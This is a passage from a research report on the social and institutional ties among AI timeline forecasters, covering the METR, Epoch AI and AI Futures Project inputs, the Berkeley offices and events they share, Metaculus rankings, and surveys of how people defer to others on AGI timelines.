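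METR's trend also cannot explain why *AI 2027* is set in 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he wrote a first draft in early 2024. METR published the trend in March 2025. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. At the time, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except tasks with many steps. Lifland and his colleagues finished the timelines forecast later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. He describes the forecast as mainly an explanation of their reasoning. METR's data may have made the team more confident in the early date they had already chosen.

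METR's numbers have had a clearer effect on the AI Futures Project's later work. METR measures uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. The project has since said that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high, because it published *AI 2027* before METR's first uplift study. That study was a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

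Uplift is now an input to one of the project's forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple model of when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median for current uplift was 2x, and he drew on several kinds of evidence:

- A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought people who expected AI to help them had been less willing to take part.
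- An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4x.
- Ryan Greenblatt, who was on METR's staff by November 2026, had privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for AI research and development labour.

Starting from 1.04x instead of 2x makes the growing quantity initially 25 times smaller, which delays the Automated Coder by four to five doublings. Starting from 4x instead of 2x brings it forward by about one and a half doublings.

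METR's study is a shared input because anyone can read it and use its numbers. Greenblatt's estimate could reach Kokotajlo only through some kind of contact. If Kokotajlo had not listed his evidence, it would be hard to distinguish the study's influence from the estimate's in the final forecast.

### How Epoch AI's data and models spread

The AI Futures Project also uses Epoch AI's data on AI companies to track Anthropic's revenue. The most informative case of borrowing involves Epoch AI's interactive model of when transformative AI will arrive, released in May 2023. The model is similar to Cotra's 2020 model but uses newer data and a different way of estimating how much computing power is needed. Anyone who runs it with its default settings uses Epoch AI's estimates of how fast spending will grow and algorithms will improve.

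Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept the model but replaced three of its inputs with forecasts from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament took place in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
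| Yearly growth in that spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress, in powers of ten | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.2 |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | Not applicable | 16% | 3.75% |

The inputs alone moved the median by 29 years, and growth in spending had the largest effect. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the tournament ended in October 2022 and Epoch AI used research that came out later. Epoch AI also warned that the model's outputs were not its researchers' overall views.

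The last two rows show how much using another group's model can change a forecast. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median probability of under 4% for transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Epoch AI's model gave 53% when run with the superforecasters' inputs. If a superforecaster and an Epoch AI researcher had both adopted the model's output as their forecast, they would have seemed to agree fairly well about 2070, at 53% and 76%.

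Some forecasters in the tournament also borrowed arguments from the six groups. They worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. One team noted that its members with higher forecasts of AI spending followed Cotra in expecting fast growth to continue. Another supported a lower forecast by citing AI Impacts for the claim that the trend could last only a few more years.

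## How far do the forecasters share cities, offices, conferences and homes?

Much of the network's in-person contact happens in and around Berkeley, California. All five groups that are organisations have a published link to Constellation, a shared office there, though the links range from staff who worked in the building to a director's praise on Constellation's website. Conference programmes list speakers but rarely attendees, and published accounts of shared homes are mostly anecdotal.

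### Cities

METR's technical staff work in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, according to its 2026 job advertisement for a *Chief Information Security Officer*. The *AI Futures Project* page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, lists the project as based in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2026 the project had openings on both coasts of the United States, so its team may not all have been in California. One version of its team page describes Romeo Dean, who forecasts the supply of AI chips, as completing a master's degree at Harvard, on the East Coast.

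Open Philanthropy has an office in San Francisco, about 45 minutes from Berkeley, according to a guide for visitors that ES and Vaidehi, two members of the effective altruism community in the East Bay, wrote in summer 2022.

| Group | Location | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Berkeley | Paper on the 2023 survey | Grace and colleagues |
| METR | Berkeley | 2026 | METR |
| AI Futures Project | San Francisco Bay Area | 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
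| Open Philanthropy | San Francisco | 2022 and November 2025 | ES and Vaidehi; Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI | Remote, with an office in Berkeley | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Metaculus's top AI forecasters | No common workplace | | |

Oxford was once a second centre. In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford to study humanity's long-term prospects, and it brought younger researchers to the city as summer fellows. Katja Grace, Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans, three of the five people who wrote the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey, gave the institute as an affiliation. Bostrom also coauthored the older expert survey with Vincent Müller, so two of the best-known early surveys of AI researchers came partly from the same institute.

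The institute closed in April 2024. Dafoe's research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent in 2021. Forethought, where Tom Davidson works, also originated in Oxford. Evans and Dafoe have since taken part in events in Berkeley. Evans led a session at a forecasting festival in June 2024, according to Manifest's published schedule, and Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, as a past guest of a conference called The Curve. London's main link to the network is the UK's AI Security Institute, which used to employ Davidson and has supported METR.

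Sharing a city is weak evidence of a personal connection, especially in a centre of the AI industry, where someone who moves to work on AI may never meet a forecaster. Comments under the visitors' guide give two reasons why so many of these organisations are in the Bay Area. One is that GiveWell, which began in New York, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved there to be closer to their funders. The other is that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Stanford and Berkeley make it probably the world's leading area for AI research, so an AI safety organisation would have good reason to go there anyway.

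ES and Vaidehi describe most members of Berkeley's effective altruism community in 2022 as people who took existential risks very seriously, expected AGI soon, or both. They found San Francisco's community more varied, with fewer people focused on AI. These are two organisers' impressions, not measurements. They would fit equally well if people who already expected AGI soon moved to Berkeley or if people came to expect it sooner after moving there.

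### Constellation and other shared offices

In July 2022 people working on AI safety and other long-term risks in Berkeley had two main shared offices. One, Lightcone, was mostly for independent researchers and small projects. About 40 people worked there in a given week and about 140 had access. The other, Constellation, was mostly for organisations. Redwood Research, which had about 30 staff, ran it and shared it with staff from Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts, ARC and several others.

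METR began as a team at ARC, so three of the six groups, or their direct predecessors, had people in the same office in mid-2022. But the ARC staff there may not have been the evaluators, because ARC also did theoretical research.

The Atlas Fellowship was also at Constellation that summer. Its co-founders included Sydney Von Arx, who later worked at METR, and Jonas Vollmer, who later became chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project. People could therefore have met at the office years before they worked for any of the six groups, and a list of current employers would not show those connections.

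Open Philanthropy helped pay for Constellation, an office that some of its own staff used. In June 2023 it recommended a $3 million grant for the office, according to *Constellation — Coworking Space*. People from about 20 organisations worked there at the time. Open Philanthropy has also recommended $3.2 million in general support and two grants totalling $16.75 million for programmes and running costs. Its staff could therefore meet people it funded at the office, as well as deal with them through applications and reports.

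Constellation has since become an independent nonprofit and grown much larger. Its undated job advertisement *Site Operations Lead* describes four floors of an office building that hosted more than 100 people a week. By June 2026 Constellation hosted over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, according to another job advertisement, *Program Coordinator (UX)*. Hundreds of other researchers make shorter visits each year.

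An office of two hundred people contains 19,900 pairs, and most of those pairs probably never have a serious conversation. But the building is designed to encourage conversation. It provides lunch and dinner, and the organisation holds weekly talks. In its job advertisements, the organisation contrasts the building with a conference, because people are there all year and can get to know each other gradually.

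#### METR's office

METR's staff also share, or have shared, a coworking space in downtown Berkeley with others in AI safety, according to *Head of People*, an undated job advertisement from when METR had about 20 staff. METR offered catered lunches and dinners there, strongly preferred candidates who could work in person, and offered help with moving to the Bay Area.

The description fits Constellation, but METR doesn't name the space. By 2025 Berkeley had at least one other AI safety coworking space, FAR Labs. In its 2026 advertisement, METR mentions only "our office in Berkeley", which could be the same space or a new one. People from METR have also visited Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, for work and events.

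#### The AI Futures Project

Some of the people behind *AI 2027* have spent time at Constellation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 382*, apparently from spring 2025, Scott Alexander recommended the space and said he was there "sometimes with the AI 2027 team". Constellation's home page quotes Daniel Kokotajlo praising the people he found there. Neither man says the AI Futures Project has its own office in the building.

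#### Epoch AI's remote staff

Epoch AI, by contrast, is fully remote, so most of its researchers' contact with each other is presumably online. According to an undated benefits sheet, all staff can use offices in Berkeley, with meals and a gym, for up to 20 days a year. Staff who live in the Bay Area or stay there for a long time can get permanent access if the leadership agrees. By comparison, someone at METR who comes in three days a week for 46 weeks a year would spend 138 days in the office.

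Epoch AI also pays for its staff to meet. In an earlier advertisement, it offered each employee $2,000 a year to work in the same place as colleagues. According to its 2026 job advertisement *Events Lead*, Epoch AI holds three staff retreats a year, as well as symposiums and workshops, and many of its events are in the Bay Area. In another version of that advertisement, it sought someone who already lived in the Bay Area and would ideally work partly from the Berkeley office. Retreats mostly strengthen ties within Epoch AI, while events with outside experts could create ties to other groups.

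Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, has had more contact with Constellation than the organization's remote policy might suggest. In a testimonial, he calls Constellation one of the most stimulating intellectual spaces he has been part of and says every lunch there leads to rich discussions about the future of AI. Testimonials tend to be enthusiastic, but his description suggests he has been to several of these lunches. It does not show that Epoch AI's other researchers talk regularly to people at METR or the AI Futures Project.

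#### Who gets in

People who share one of these offices probably had similar concerns before they arrived. In 2022, applicants to Lightcone and Constellation were unlikely to get regular access, and those who failed might not learn why. Constellation's *Programs* now offers ongoing access to established people and organisations whose work closely fits its mission of reducing risks from advanced AI and who would benefit from being near its network. Someone who expects AI progress to stall for decades would therefore have little reason to apply.

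The office also seems to change people's views. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, told Constellation that talking to safety researchers there was "an essential part of how I formed my views" on the dangers of AI and on which research to prioritise. This is first-hand evidence of influence, but Constellation chose the quotation for its website, and Marks was not talking about timelines.

### Conferences, dinners and retreats

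Published speaker lists contain few people from the six groups. The table counts only people listed with a job or other description. It leaves out Alexander, who coauthored *AI 2027* and appeared on two of the lists, because he is not on the AI Futures Project's staff.

| Event | People listed | From the six groups |
|---|---|---|
| The Curve, 2024 and 2025 (selected guests) | 50 | 1 (Kokotajlo) |
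| The Curve, October 2026 | 88 | 0 |
| Manifest, June 2025 | 16 | 1 (Joe Carlsmith, Open Philanthropy) |

The 2026 figures come from *The Curve*, where Golden Gate Institute for AI promised many more speakers. The closest to a match was Alexander Berger, who is chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving but not one of its AI forecasters. Including him would bring the total to three of 154 entries, or about 2%.

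These low numbers do not mean that forecasters stayed away. The Curve's organisers deliberately invite politicians, trade unionists, writers and executives along with AI researchers, so no single group would fill much of the programme. Most participants are also missing from the lists. In *What I Saw Around The Curve*, the writer Eli Pariser put one year's attendance at about 350, so the 50 selected guests from 2024 and 2025 were at most about a seventh of those who came. For Manifest 2025, the organisers named another 35 likely guests without saying where they worked.

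#### Manifest

Manifest is a festival of prediction markets and forecasting at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue run by the organisation behind LessWrong. Daniel Filan interviewed Ajeya Cotra on stage at the 2024 festival in June, and by 2026 both were working at METR. They may well have known each other already, so the interview is better evidence that they were acquainted than that they met at Manifest.

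Metaculus was there too, with a session by Deger Turan and Tom Liptay about a $120,000 tournament for forecasting bots. Two other sessions were about *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay predicting very rapid AI progress. People read and discussed the essay at one, and at the other they planned to turn its claims into questions for Metaculus or a similar site. A conference can thus lead attendees, and later the people who answer the questions online, to draw on the same person's argument.

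A few hours of discussion may not change anyone's mind. In another session that year, Alexander, Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute and the facilitator Misha Glouberman asked why people disagree so much about the risk from AI. According to the session's description, the institute's efforts to have people with different views debate the risk "don't seem to shift anyone's opinion much".

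By 2026 Manifest had also become the last of three events held over ten days at Lighthaven, after a festival for writers and a "summer camp" for working together and talking around campfires. The organisers expected 500 to 650 people at Manifest (2026) alone and advertised overnight rooms at the venue. Someone who stayed all ten days could get to know the other guests far better than someone who came to give a talk.

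#### The Curve

The Curve provides some rare evidence about what participants at such an event believed. At the 2025 conference, people put pins in boards to show their views. On one board, they rated how important AI will be, on a scale where 8 meant as important as electricity or the internet, 9 as important as fire or agriculture, and 10 comparable to the rise of the human species. An attendee's account, *Bending the Curve*, reports dozens of pins, most of them at 10 and only one at 8. The person who had set up the board then explained in a comment that the pin at 8 was one of three placed as examples, so nobody had voted that low.

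Selection almost certainly explains part of this agreement, because the conference's organisers say that participants share the expectation that AI will be transformative. Influence may also explain some of it, since people could see the earlier pins before they placed their own. The attendee noticed that answers clustered on another board, about how the future would unfold. Secret ballots before and after the conference would have helped to separate the two explanations.

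People at the conference also argued about timelines, and some took part in a tabletop exercise in the style of *AI 2027*, as they had the year before. Participants in such an exercise act out how AI companies and governments might behave as AI improves. They could come away thinking in terms of the AI Futures Project's scenario even if they had never met the people who wrote it.

#### Monthly dinners

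The AI Impacts dinners that Alexander described were smaller than any of these conferences and were held monthly. Regular guests could therefore meet about twelve times a year, rather than once at an annual conference, and probably talk for longer. The dinners show that AI Impacts had a wide social circle, but Alexander doesn't name the guests, so it's unclear which other forecasters were in it.

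### Homes

In 2022, people in Berkeley's effective altruism community generally lived in group houses or flats of three to nine people, according to ES and Vaidehi. Two of the houses held monthly dinners as part of the community's public events, and others hosted parties and more informal dinners. Even people who lived alone could therefore do much of their socializing in group houses.

Rent was an important reason for living in group houses. A single room within 15 minutes' walk of downtown Berkeley, where both shared offices were, usually cost $1,600 to $1,800 a month, while a place in a shared bedroom cost $900 to $1,200. According to the guide's advice for visitors from other countries, sharing a bedroom was fairly normal for young people in the area. Many people with no interest in AI also lived in group houses, so a forecaster who lived in one had not necessarily joined it for the ideas.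 But rent alone doesn't explain the choice of housemates, since people looking for a room often used the community's own online groups.

The guide describes one summer when fellowships and other programmes brought an unusually large number of visitors to Berkeley, and says it was unclear how much of the activity would continue. It also covers the whole effective altruism community, most of whose members were not forecasters. Many forecasters, including most of Epoch AI's remote staff, presumably lived elsewhere.

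*Visiting Fellow*, a listing with an October 2025 deadline, says that Constellation gives researchers housing, travel, weekday meals and access to its workspace at any hour for three to six months. Fellows must come in at least three days a week. The listing doesn't specify whether they live together or in separate flats. If they live together, they could share a home, an office and most of their meals for up to six months.

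A temporary stay can also lead to a permanent move. Alex Mallen, a former visiting fellow who now works at Redwood Research, says that without the fellowship he probably would not have moved to Berkeley long-term or got his job, at least not within a year. Redwood is not one of the six groups, but METR and other organisations in the area also recruit people who have been through Constellation's programmes.

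Neither the guide nor the fellowship listing includes a count of AI forecasters who live together, so claims about their shared homes rest on anecdotes. These may overstate how common shared homes are, because people are more likely to mention a house with three well-known forecasters than thirty forecasters who live alone or with their families. They may also miss some shared homes, because many people keep their living arrangements private. People also move often, so anecdotes may be out of date.

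If forecasters across METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project had similar views, living together could not directly explain most of that similarity. The three organisations' staff lists name 62 people, who form 1,891 pairs. Even if 25 of them lived in five houses of five, which is implausible, only 50 pairs (ten per house) would live together, less than 3% of the total. Housing could still make particular housemates think alike, and those housemates could influence many colleagues.

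A survey could replace the anecdotes without exposing anyone's private life. It would only need to ask forecasters how many other forecasters they live with now and how many they lived with in earlier years, and publish the totals. The totals would have to combine the organisations, because in a team of seven even a total could reveal who lives with whom.

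## Do top forecasters on Metaculus and in open contests belong to the same network?

Some top forecasters do belong to the same network, including several of the best known. Ajeya Cotra came third in an open survey of forecasts for 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has led the all-time ranking of an open contest, and at least three people have gone from Metaculus to work for or with Epoch AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether most of the others near the top of these rankings belong, because those forecasters use usernames or nobody has published their names.

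### How Metaculus ranks forecasters and combines their predictions

Metaculus's scores start from the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, people get the best average score under this rule by reporting what they really believe. The Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. The site adds these scores up, so members who answer many questions do well. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

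$$\text{Peer}_i = \frac{100}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(\ln p_i - \ln p_j\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to the actual outcome, and $n$ is the number of forecasters. If three people give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% to an event that then happens, their Peer scores are about +93, +22 and −115, which add up to zero. Metaculus averages each member's score over the life of the question, so early forecasts count too.

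The Peer ranking orders members by their average score, weighted by how much of the time each question was open their forecasts covered. Anyone whose coverage adds up to fewer than 30 full questions is treated as having covered 30, so one lucky answer is unlikely to win a medal. The top 1% get gold. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, staff and moderators can't win medals for what they do while in those roles, so the rankings leave out some of the people whose ties would be easiest to document.

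Metaculus has no standing ranking specific to AI, although a tournament about AI can have its own. A "top AI forecaster" is therefore someone who ranks highly in general and often answers AI questions. Nobody has yet earned a rank by forecasting AGI correctly, and one of the site's AGI questions is scheduled to close in 2200.

A high rank also gives a member no extra weight in the site's main forecast. The Community Prediction is a median that favours recent forecasts, whoever made them, and it leaves out bots by default. In November 2024 Metaculus retired the version weighted by track record that Scott Alexander had described. That version had been barely more accurate, with a Brier score (a measure of error) of 0.107 on questions that resolved in 2021, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction. Even if every top AI forecaster worked for one of the other five groups, they could move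 the median only slightly with their own forecasts, though they might persuade other members.

### Who are the named forecasters?

Metaculus uses its leaderboards to select its Pro Forecasters, whom clients can hire. Its public page for clients introduces only three of the 30 or more Pro Forecasters, two by first name alone. All three work on questions about AI, among other subjects.

Peter Wildeford co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the research group Rethink Priorities, according to Metaculus. Both organizations have links to the six groups. Rethink Priorities was Epoch AI's fiscal sponsor at launch, providing its legal and financial home. Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead were fellows at the institute before they joined the AI Futures Project. The second Pro, Isabel, was a research fellow at Coefficient Giving, on a team that compared causes within global catastrophic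 risks. The third, Scott, contributed to a COVID-19 forecasting project at the Future of Humanity Institute but has no visible tie to the other five groups.

Metaculus may have picked these three because they have impressive employers, so they are a poor guide to the other Pros. It usually quotes those by username, such as Jgalt and Zaldath, and a username could belong to a METR researcher or to someone who has never met an AI forecaster. An AGI question from January 2020 is credited only to "Anthony", who is presumably the site's co-founder Anthony Aguirre but could be someone else.

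One pseudonymous Metaculus Pro, exmateriae, has publicly described a tie to Epoch AI. exmateriae, a lawyer by profession, wrote a report on robot production with Jean-Stanislas Denain, then at Epoch AI, and credits a high Metaculus ranking for the chance to work with the organization. exmateriae also says that some Pros on private projects were directly involved in the AI ecosystem, and that the Pros Metaculus has chosen for AI questions expect much faster progress than superforecasters do. If so, Metaculus's paid AI panels may be closer to the network than its membership as a whole. But this is one member's impression, and exmateriae didn't want to say much about the private projects.

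### From Metaculus to Epoch AI

Ege Erdil made the clearest move from Metaculus to Epoch AI. Tamay Besiroglu, who led strategy for Metaculus before co-founding Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he met Erdil on a Metaculus Discord server. Besiroglu was then a graduate student in economics at Cambridge, and Erdil was studying computer science in Ankara. Besiroglu thought Erdil knew more about economic growth and its history than almost any of his fellow students at Cambridge. They began to collaborate often, and Epoch AI later hired Erdil.

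An early version of Epoch AI's launch page lists Erdil, then an undergraduate, as a technical adviser. He later became a researcher there, and both he and Besiroglu have since left. Erdil still directs readers of his Alignment Forum profile to his Metaculus account.

Matthew Barnett is a weaker case. He was a staff researcher at Epoch AI, which now lists him as a former employee. Its biographies of him mention his computer science degree and his interest in the effects of AI, but not Metaculus.

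The people these moves brought into the network have disagreed about when AGI will arrive. Erdil has argued that it is several decades away, while Lifland's median was around 2031 when Epoch AI compared the two. Both were active on open forecasting sites before they joined their organisations. Besiroglu's account suggests that Epoch AI wanted Erdil for his knowledge of economics, not for a particular timeline.

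### Eli Lifland and Samotsvety

Lifland became known through an open contest that began as CSET-Foretell, at a Georgetown University research centre, then became INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. He competed in a team called Samotsvety with Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin. The contest scored teams relative to other forecasters, and lower scores were better. Samotsvety won in 2020 with −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the contest's professional forecasters.

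By September 2022, the team's members held the top four places in the overall ranking, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. Lifland had also won one Metaculus tournament and come second in another. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he was first on RAND's all-time leaderboard when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. He has since dropped to second.

He therefore earned his record mostly in open competition, much of it before the AI Futures Project existed. The record covers short-run questions on many subjects, so it is good evidence of general forecasting skill but much weaker evidence that he can predict the date of AGI.

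Samotsvety also has links to Metaculus. Metaculus thanked Sempere for first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score. Juan Cambeiro has been an analyst for the site. Molly Hickman is a product manager there and ranks fifth on RAND's leaderboard, according to her undated Federation of American Scientists biography, *Molly Hickman*.

Samotsvety published profiles of 16 members, mostly dated 2023. Only three of them, Lifland, Cambeiro and Hickman, have a visible job at Metaculus or one of the other five groups. The others included students, a former public health doctor and someone in finance, but all were connected to Lifland through the team.

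### The AI Digest survey

In the AI Digest survey, anyone could forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mainly through its posts on X and its monthly newsletter. Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth.

Nearly three-quarters of respondents reported professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters thought it had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI describes this combination of views as fairly common in the AI safety community. The median forecast among researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047, under the same definition of HLMI. The AI Digest survey came more than a year later, which may explain part of the gap, but the two surveys' respondents were also very different.

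Respondents with early and late timelines were about equally accurate. On the five AI benchmarks, those who expected HLMI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059. This difference is tiny given that individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The early group tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone who believes benchmarks are a poor guide to HLMI can expect AI to do very well on them and still think HLMI is far off, and a year of results cannot settle whether they are right.

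Respondents also badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, which may be partly because they were all given the same, partly outdated starting figure. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest's starting figure was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of it dated from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied by two or three, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the newer figure, so the old figure explains only part of the error. The rest came from growth of almost fivefold in a year, which few people are likely to have predicted.

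### How many of the top forecasters have a tie?

The table compares three lists. An indirect tie means a link through a teammate or through an organisation that the forecaster co-founded.

| List | People | Worked for or with one of the groups, or for Metaculus | Indirect tie only | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND contest, top four in September 2022 | 4 | 2 (Lifland, Hickman) | 2 (Sempere, Yagudin) | 0 |
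| AI Digest survey, top 14 | 14 | 1 (Cotra) | 1 (Wildeford) | 12 |
| Metaculus Pro Forecasters | More than 30 | 2 (Isabel, exmateriae) | 1 (Wildeford) | About 90% |

On the AI Digest leaderboard, two of the top 14 have a known tie, and the status of the other 12 cannot be determined. The true share with a tie is probably higher, since Epoch AI named Cotra and Wildeford only as examples of respondents with serious credentials. In the RAND contest, all of the top four have a tie, but they were on one team, and their names are inferred from the ranks that members reported. The figure for the Pros is approximate because it combines a team size from 2022 with later biographies. The last column includes Scott, who could have a tie that his short biography leaves out.

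Metaculus could produce a better figure by asking its top 100 members whether they have worked for, advised or received money from any of the other groups, and publishing only the total.

### What does open entry do for independence?

Open entry lets in people employers would probably never have found, such as a lawyer or a student in Ankara. It also lets unknown forecasters outscore famous ones in public. But it doesn't determine who hears about a contest. A survey that recruits through one newsletter will mostly get that newsletter's readers, who may share assumptions even if they have never met.

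Adding more of the same readers does little to fix this. Suppose each forecaster's error has a personal part, typically ten years, and a part that everyone shares, typically five. If the personal parts are independent, the typical error of the average of $n$ forecasts is

$$\sqrt{5^2 + \frac{10^2}{n}}$$

With 421 forecasters, the personal part shrinks to about half a year, but the total is still just over five years. Metaculus likewise cautions that its own crowd's biases generally balance out only if the whole group is not biased in the same way.

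Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't sway later ones. But it also encourages members to explain their reasoning in comments and learn from each other, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. This should make individual forecasts better but less independent.

### Is Metaculus an outside check on the other five groups?

Metaculus is a useful check on questions that resolve within a year or two, because the outcome decides who was right regardless of their ties. Its record on AI has been mixed. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, published by Open Philanthropy, Prieto (2023) found that the forecasts did only slightly better than chance. They averaged a log score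 of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier series of AI questions, averaging 1.77 on the numerical ones. Their questions were different and perhaps easier, and only 11 of the numerical ones had resolved. Still, Prieto's comparison gives no reason to think that including people from the AI safety community made the forecasts worse.

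AGI timelines can't be scored in this way yet. In early December 2026, the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* had about 1,900 forecasters and a median of April 2030. Most of them presumably have no job in the network, so the median doesn't just repeat the views of the other groups' staff. But the main factors shown beside the forecast included a 10 November post in which the AI Futures Project argued that an intelligence explosion in 2027 looked likely after all. Averaging the AI Futures Project's date with the Metaculus median may therefore count some of the same reasoning twice.

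Metaculus records the exact time of each forecast, so it could estimate how much such posts affect forecasts. If many members switched to earlier dates in the days after 10 November, and there was little other AI news then, the post would be a likely cause. If they hardly changed their dates, there would be more reason to treat the Metaculus median as a separate opinion.

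## How could these ties make forecasts more alike?

Ties between forecasters could make their forecasts more alike in four main ways. People can adopt the forecast of someone they trust, persuade each other with arguments, keep quiet about unpopular views, or choose colleagues who already agree with them. Each would leave different evidence.

| Route | How it makes forecasts alike | What an observer would see |
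|---|---|---|
| Deference | Someone adopts a trusted person's forecast | The follower gives nearly the same date, cannot explain it in detail and changes it when the trusted person does |
| Exchange of arguments | Someone hears a good argument and revises a forecast | The person can name the argument, and strangers who read it move in the same direction |
| Social cost of dissent | Someone hides or softens an unpopular view | Anonymous forecasts vary more than public ones, and dissenters go quiet or leave |
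| Selection | People who already agree join the same group | Their forecasts were close before they met and get no closer afterwards |

The routes can also combine. Someone might take a job at a forecasting group because she expects AGI soon, then move her forecast even earlier because a colleague she admires has an earlier one. Forecasters who rely on the same data may agree without any contact.

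### Deference

In 2022 Sam Clarke argued in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that few people who report a timeline have done the work to form their own. Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's views as independent when all the knowledge behind them came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". They would then become overconfident by counting the same view as new evidence each time they heard it. Clarke also worried that people who talk to each other most would converge on similar dates for no good reason.

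Suppose that five people report a date for AGI. Ana's own analysis gives 2032, and Ben's gives 2048. The other three trust Ana and repeat her date. Only two of the five forecasts are independent, and their average is 2040. Someone who counts all five separately would get an average of about 2035, and might think that a consensus is forming.

That person would also be too confident in the average. If Ana's and Ben's errors are independent and typically ten years, the average of five independent forecasts of the same quality would typically be wrong by about 4.5 years. The typical error of this average is much larger, because Ana's error counts four times:

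$$10\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2} \approx 8.2 \text{ years}$$

Averaging only Ana's and Ben's dates would give a typical error of 7.1 years, so including the three copies makes the simple average worse. The three followers may still have been sensible to copy Ana, since they might have done worse alone, but the harm comes from not saying that they copied her.

Clarke asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and how. In one of Clarke's examples, someone spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's model and gets a median of 2030. That forecast is only partly independent, because the person chose the inputs but used Cotra's model structure.

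#### The 2022 survey

Clarke ran a survey in October 2022, at Daniel Kokotajlo's suggestion, to find out whom people defer to on AI timelines, and published the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). Anyone could take part, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong did. They named, in order, the three people or sources they deferred to most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own judgement.

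Respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came next, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke also scored the answers by rank, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

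Because some of these people rely on similar assumptions or arguments, Clarke and a collaborator, McCaffary, also counted the answers in five clusters:

- Open Philanthropy: Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and "Bioanchors", the name of Cotra's 2020 model
- MIRI: Yudkowsky and the institute itself
- Kokotajlo, on his own
- the respondents' own views
- everyone else, including Metaculus

Clarke said the name of the Open Philanthropy cluster was not meant as a substantive claim. But four of the five people whom respondents named most, apart from themselves, already had ties to the six groups. Yudkowsky was the exception. If two of these four influenced each other, the effect could reach many people who had never met either of them.

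The survey probably understates deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to people in the main clusters. Clarke was also surprised by how many respondents relied on their own views, and thought that such people might have been keener to respond because having your own view is "cool". A commenter suggested that even anonymous respondents may not like to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own. The survey didn't specify how much thought someone must give an argument for their view to count as independent, so respondents may have used different standards.

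The respondents were volunteers and are unlikely to be typical even of the two forums' users. They said whom they deferred to most, but not how much weight they gave each person. As far as anyone knows, they were mostly consumers of forecasts, so the results don't establish that professional forecasters defer to one another. One commenter noted that when Epoch AI weighted forecasts, it gave more weight to Samotsvety and Metaculus than the respondents did, and less to Cotra. The survey predates ChatGPT's release, so people might well give different names today.

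#### Should people have their own timelines?

People in this community accept that they have to defer on most subjects. The November 2025 post *Tools for deferring gracefully* starts from the premise that no one can study every important question, but warns that deference can lead many people to make the same mistake and can make an open question look settled.

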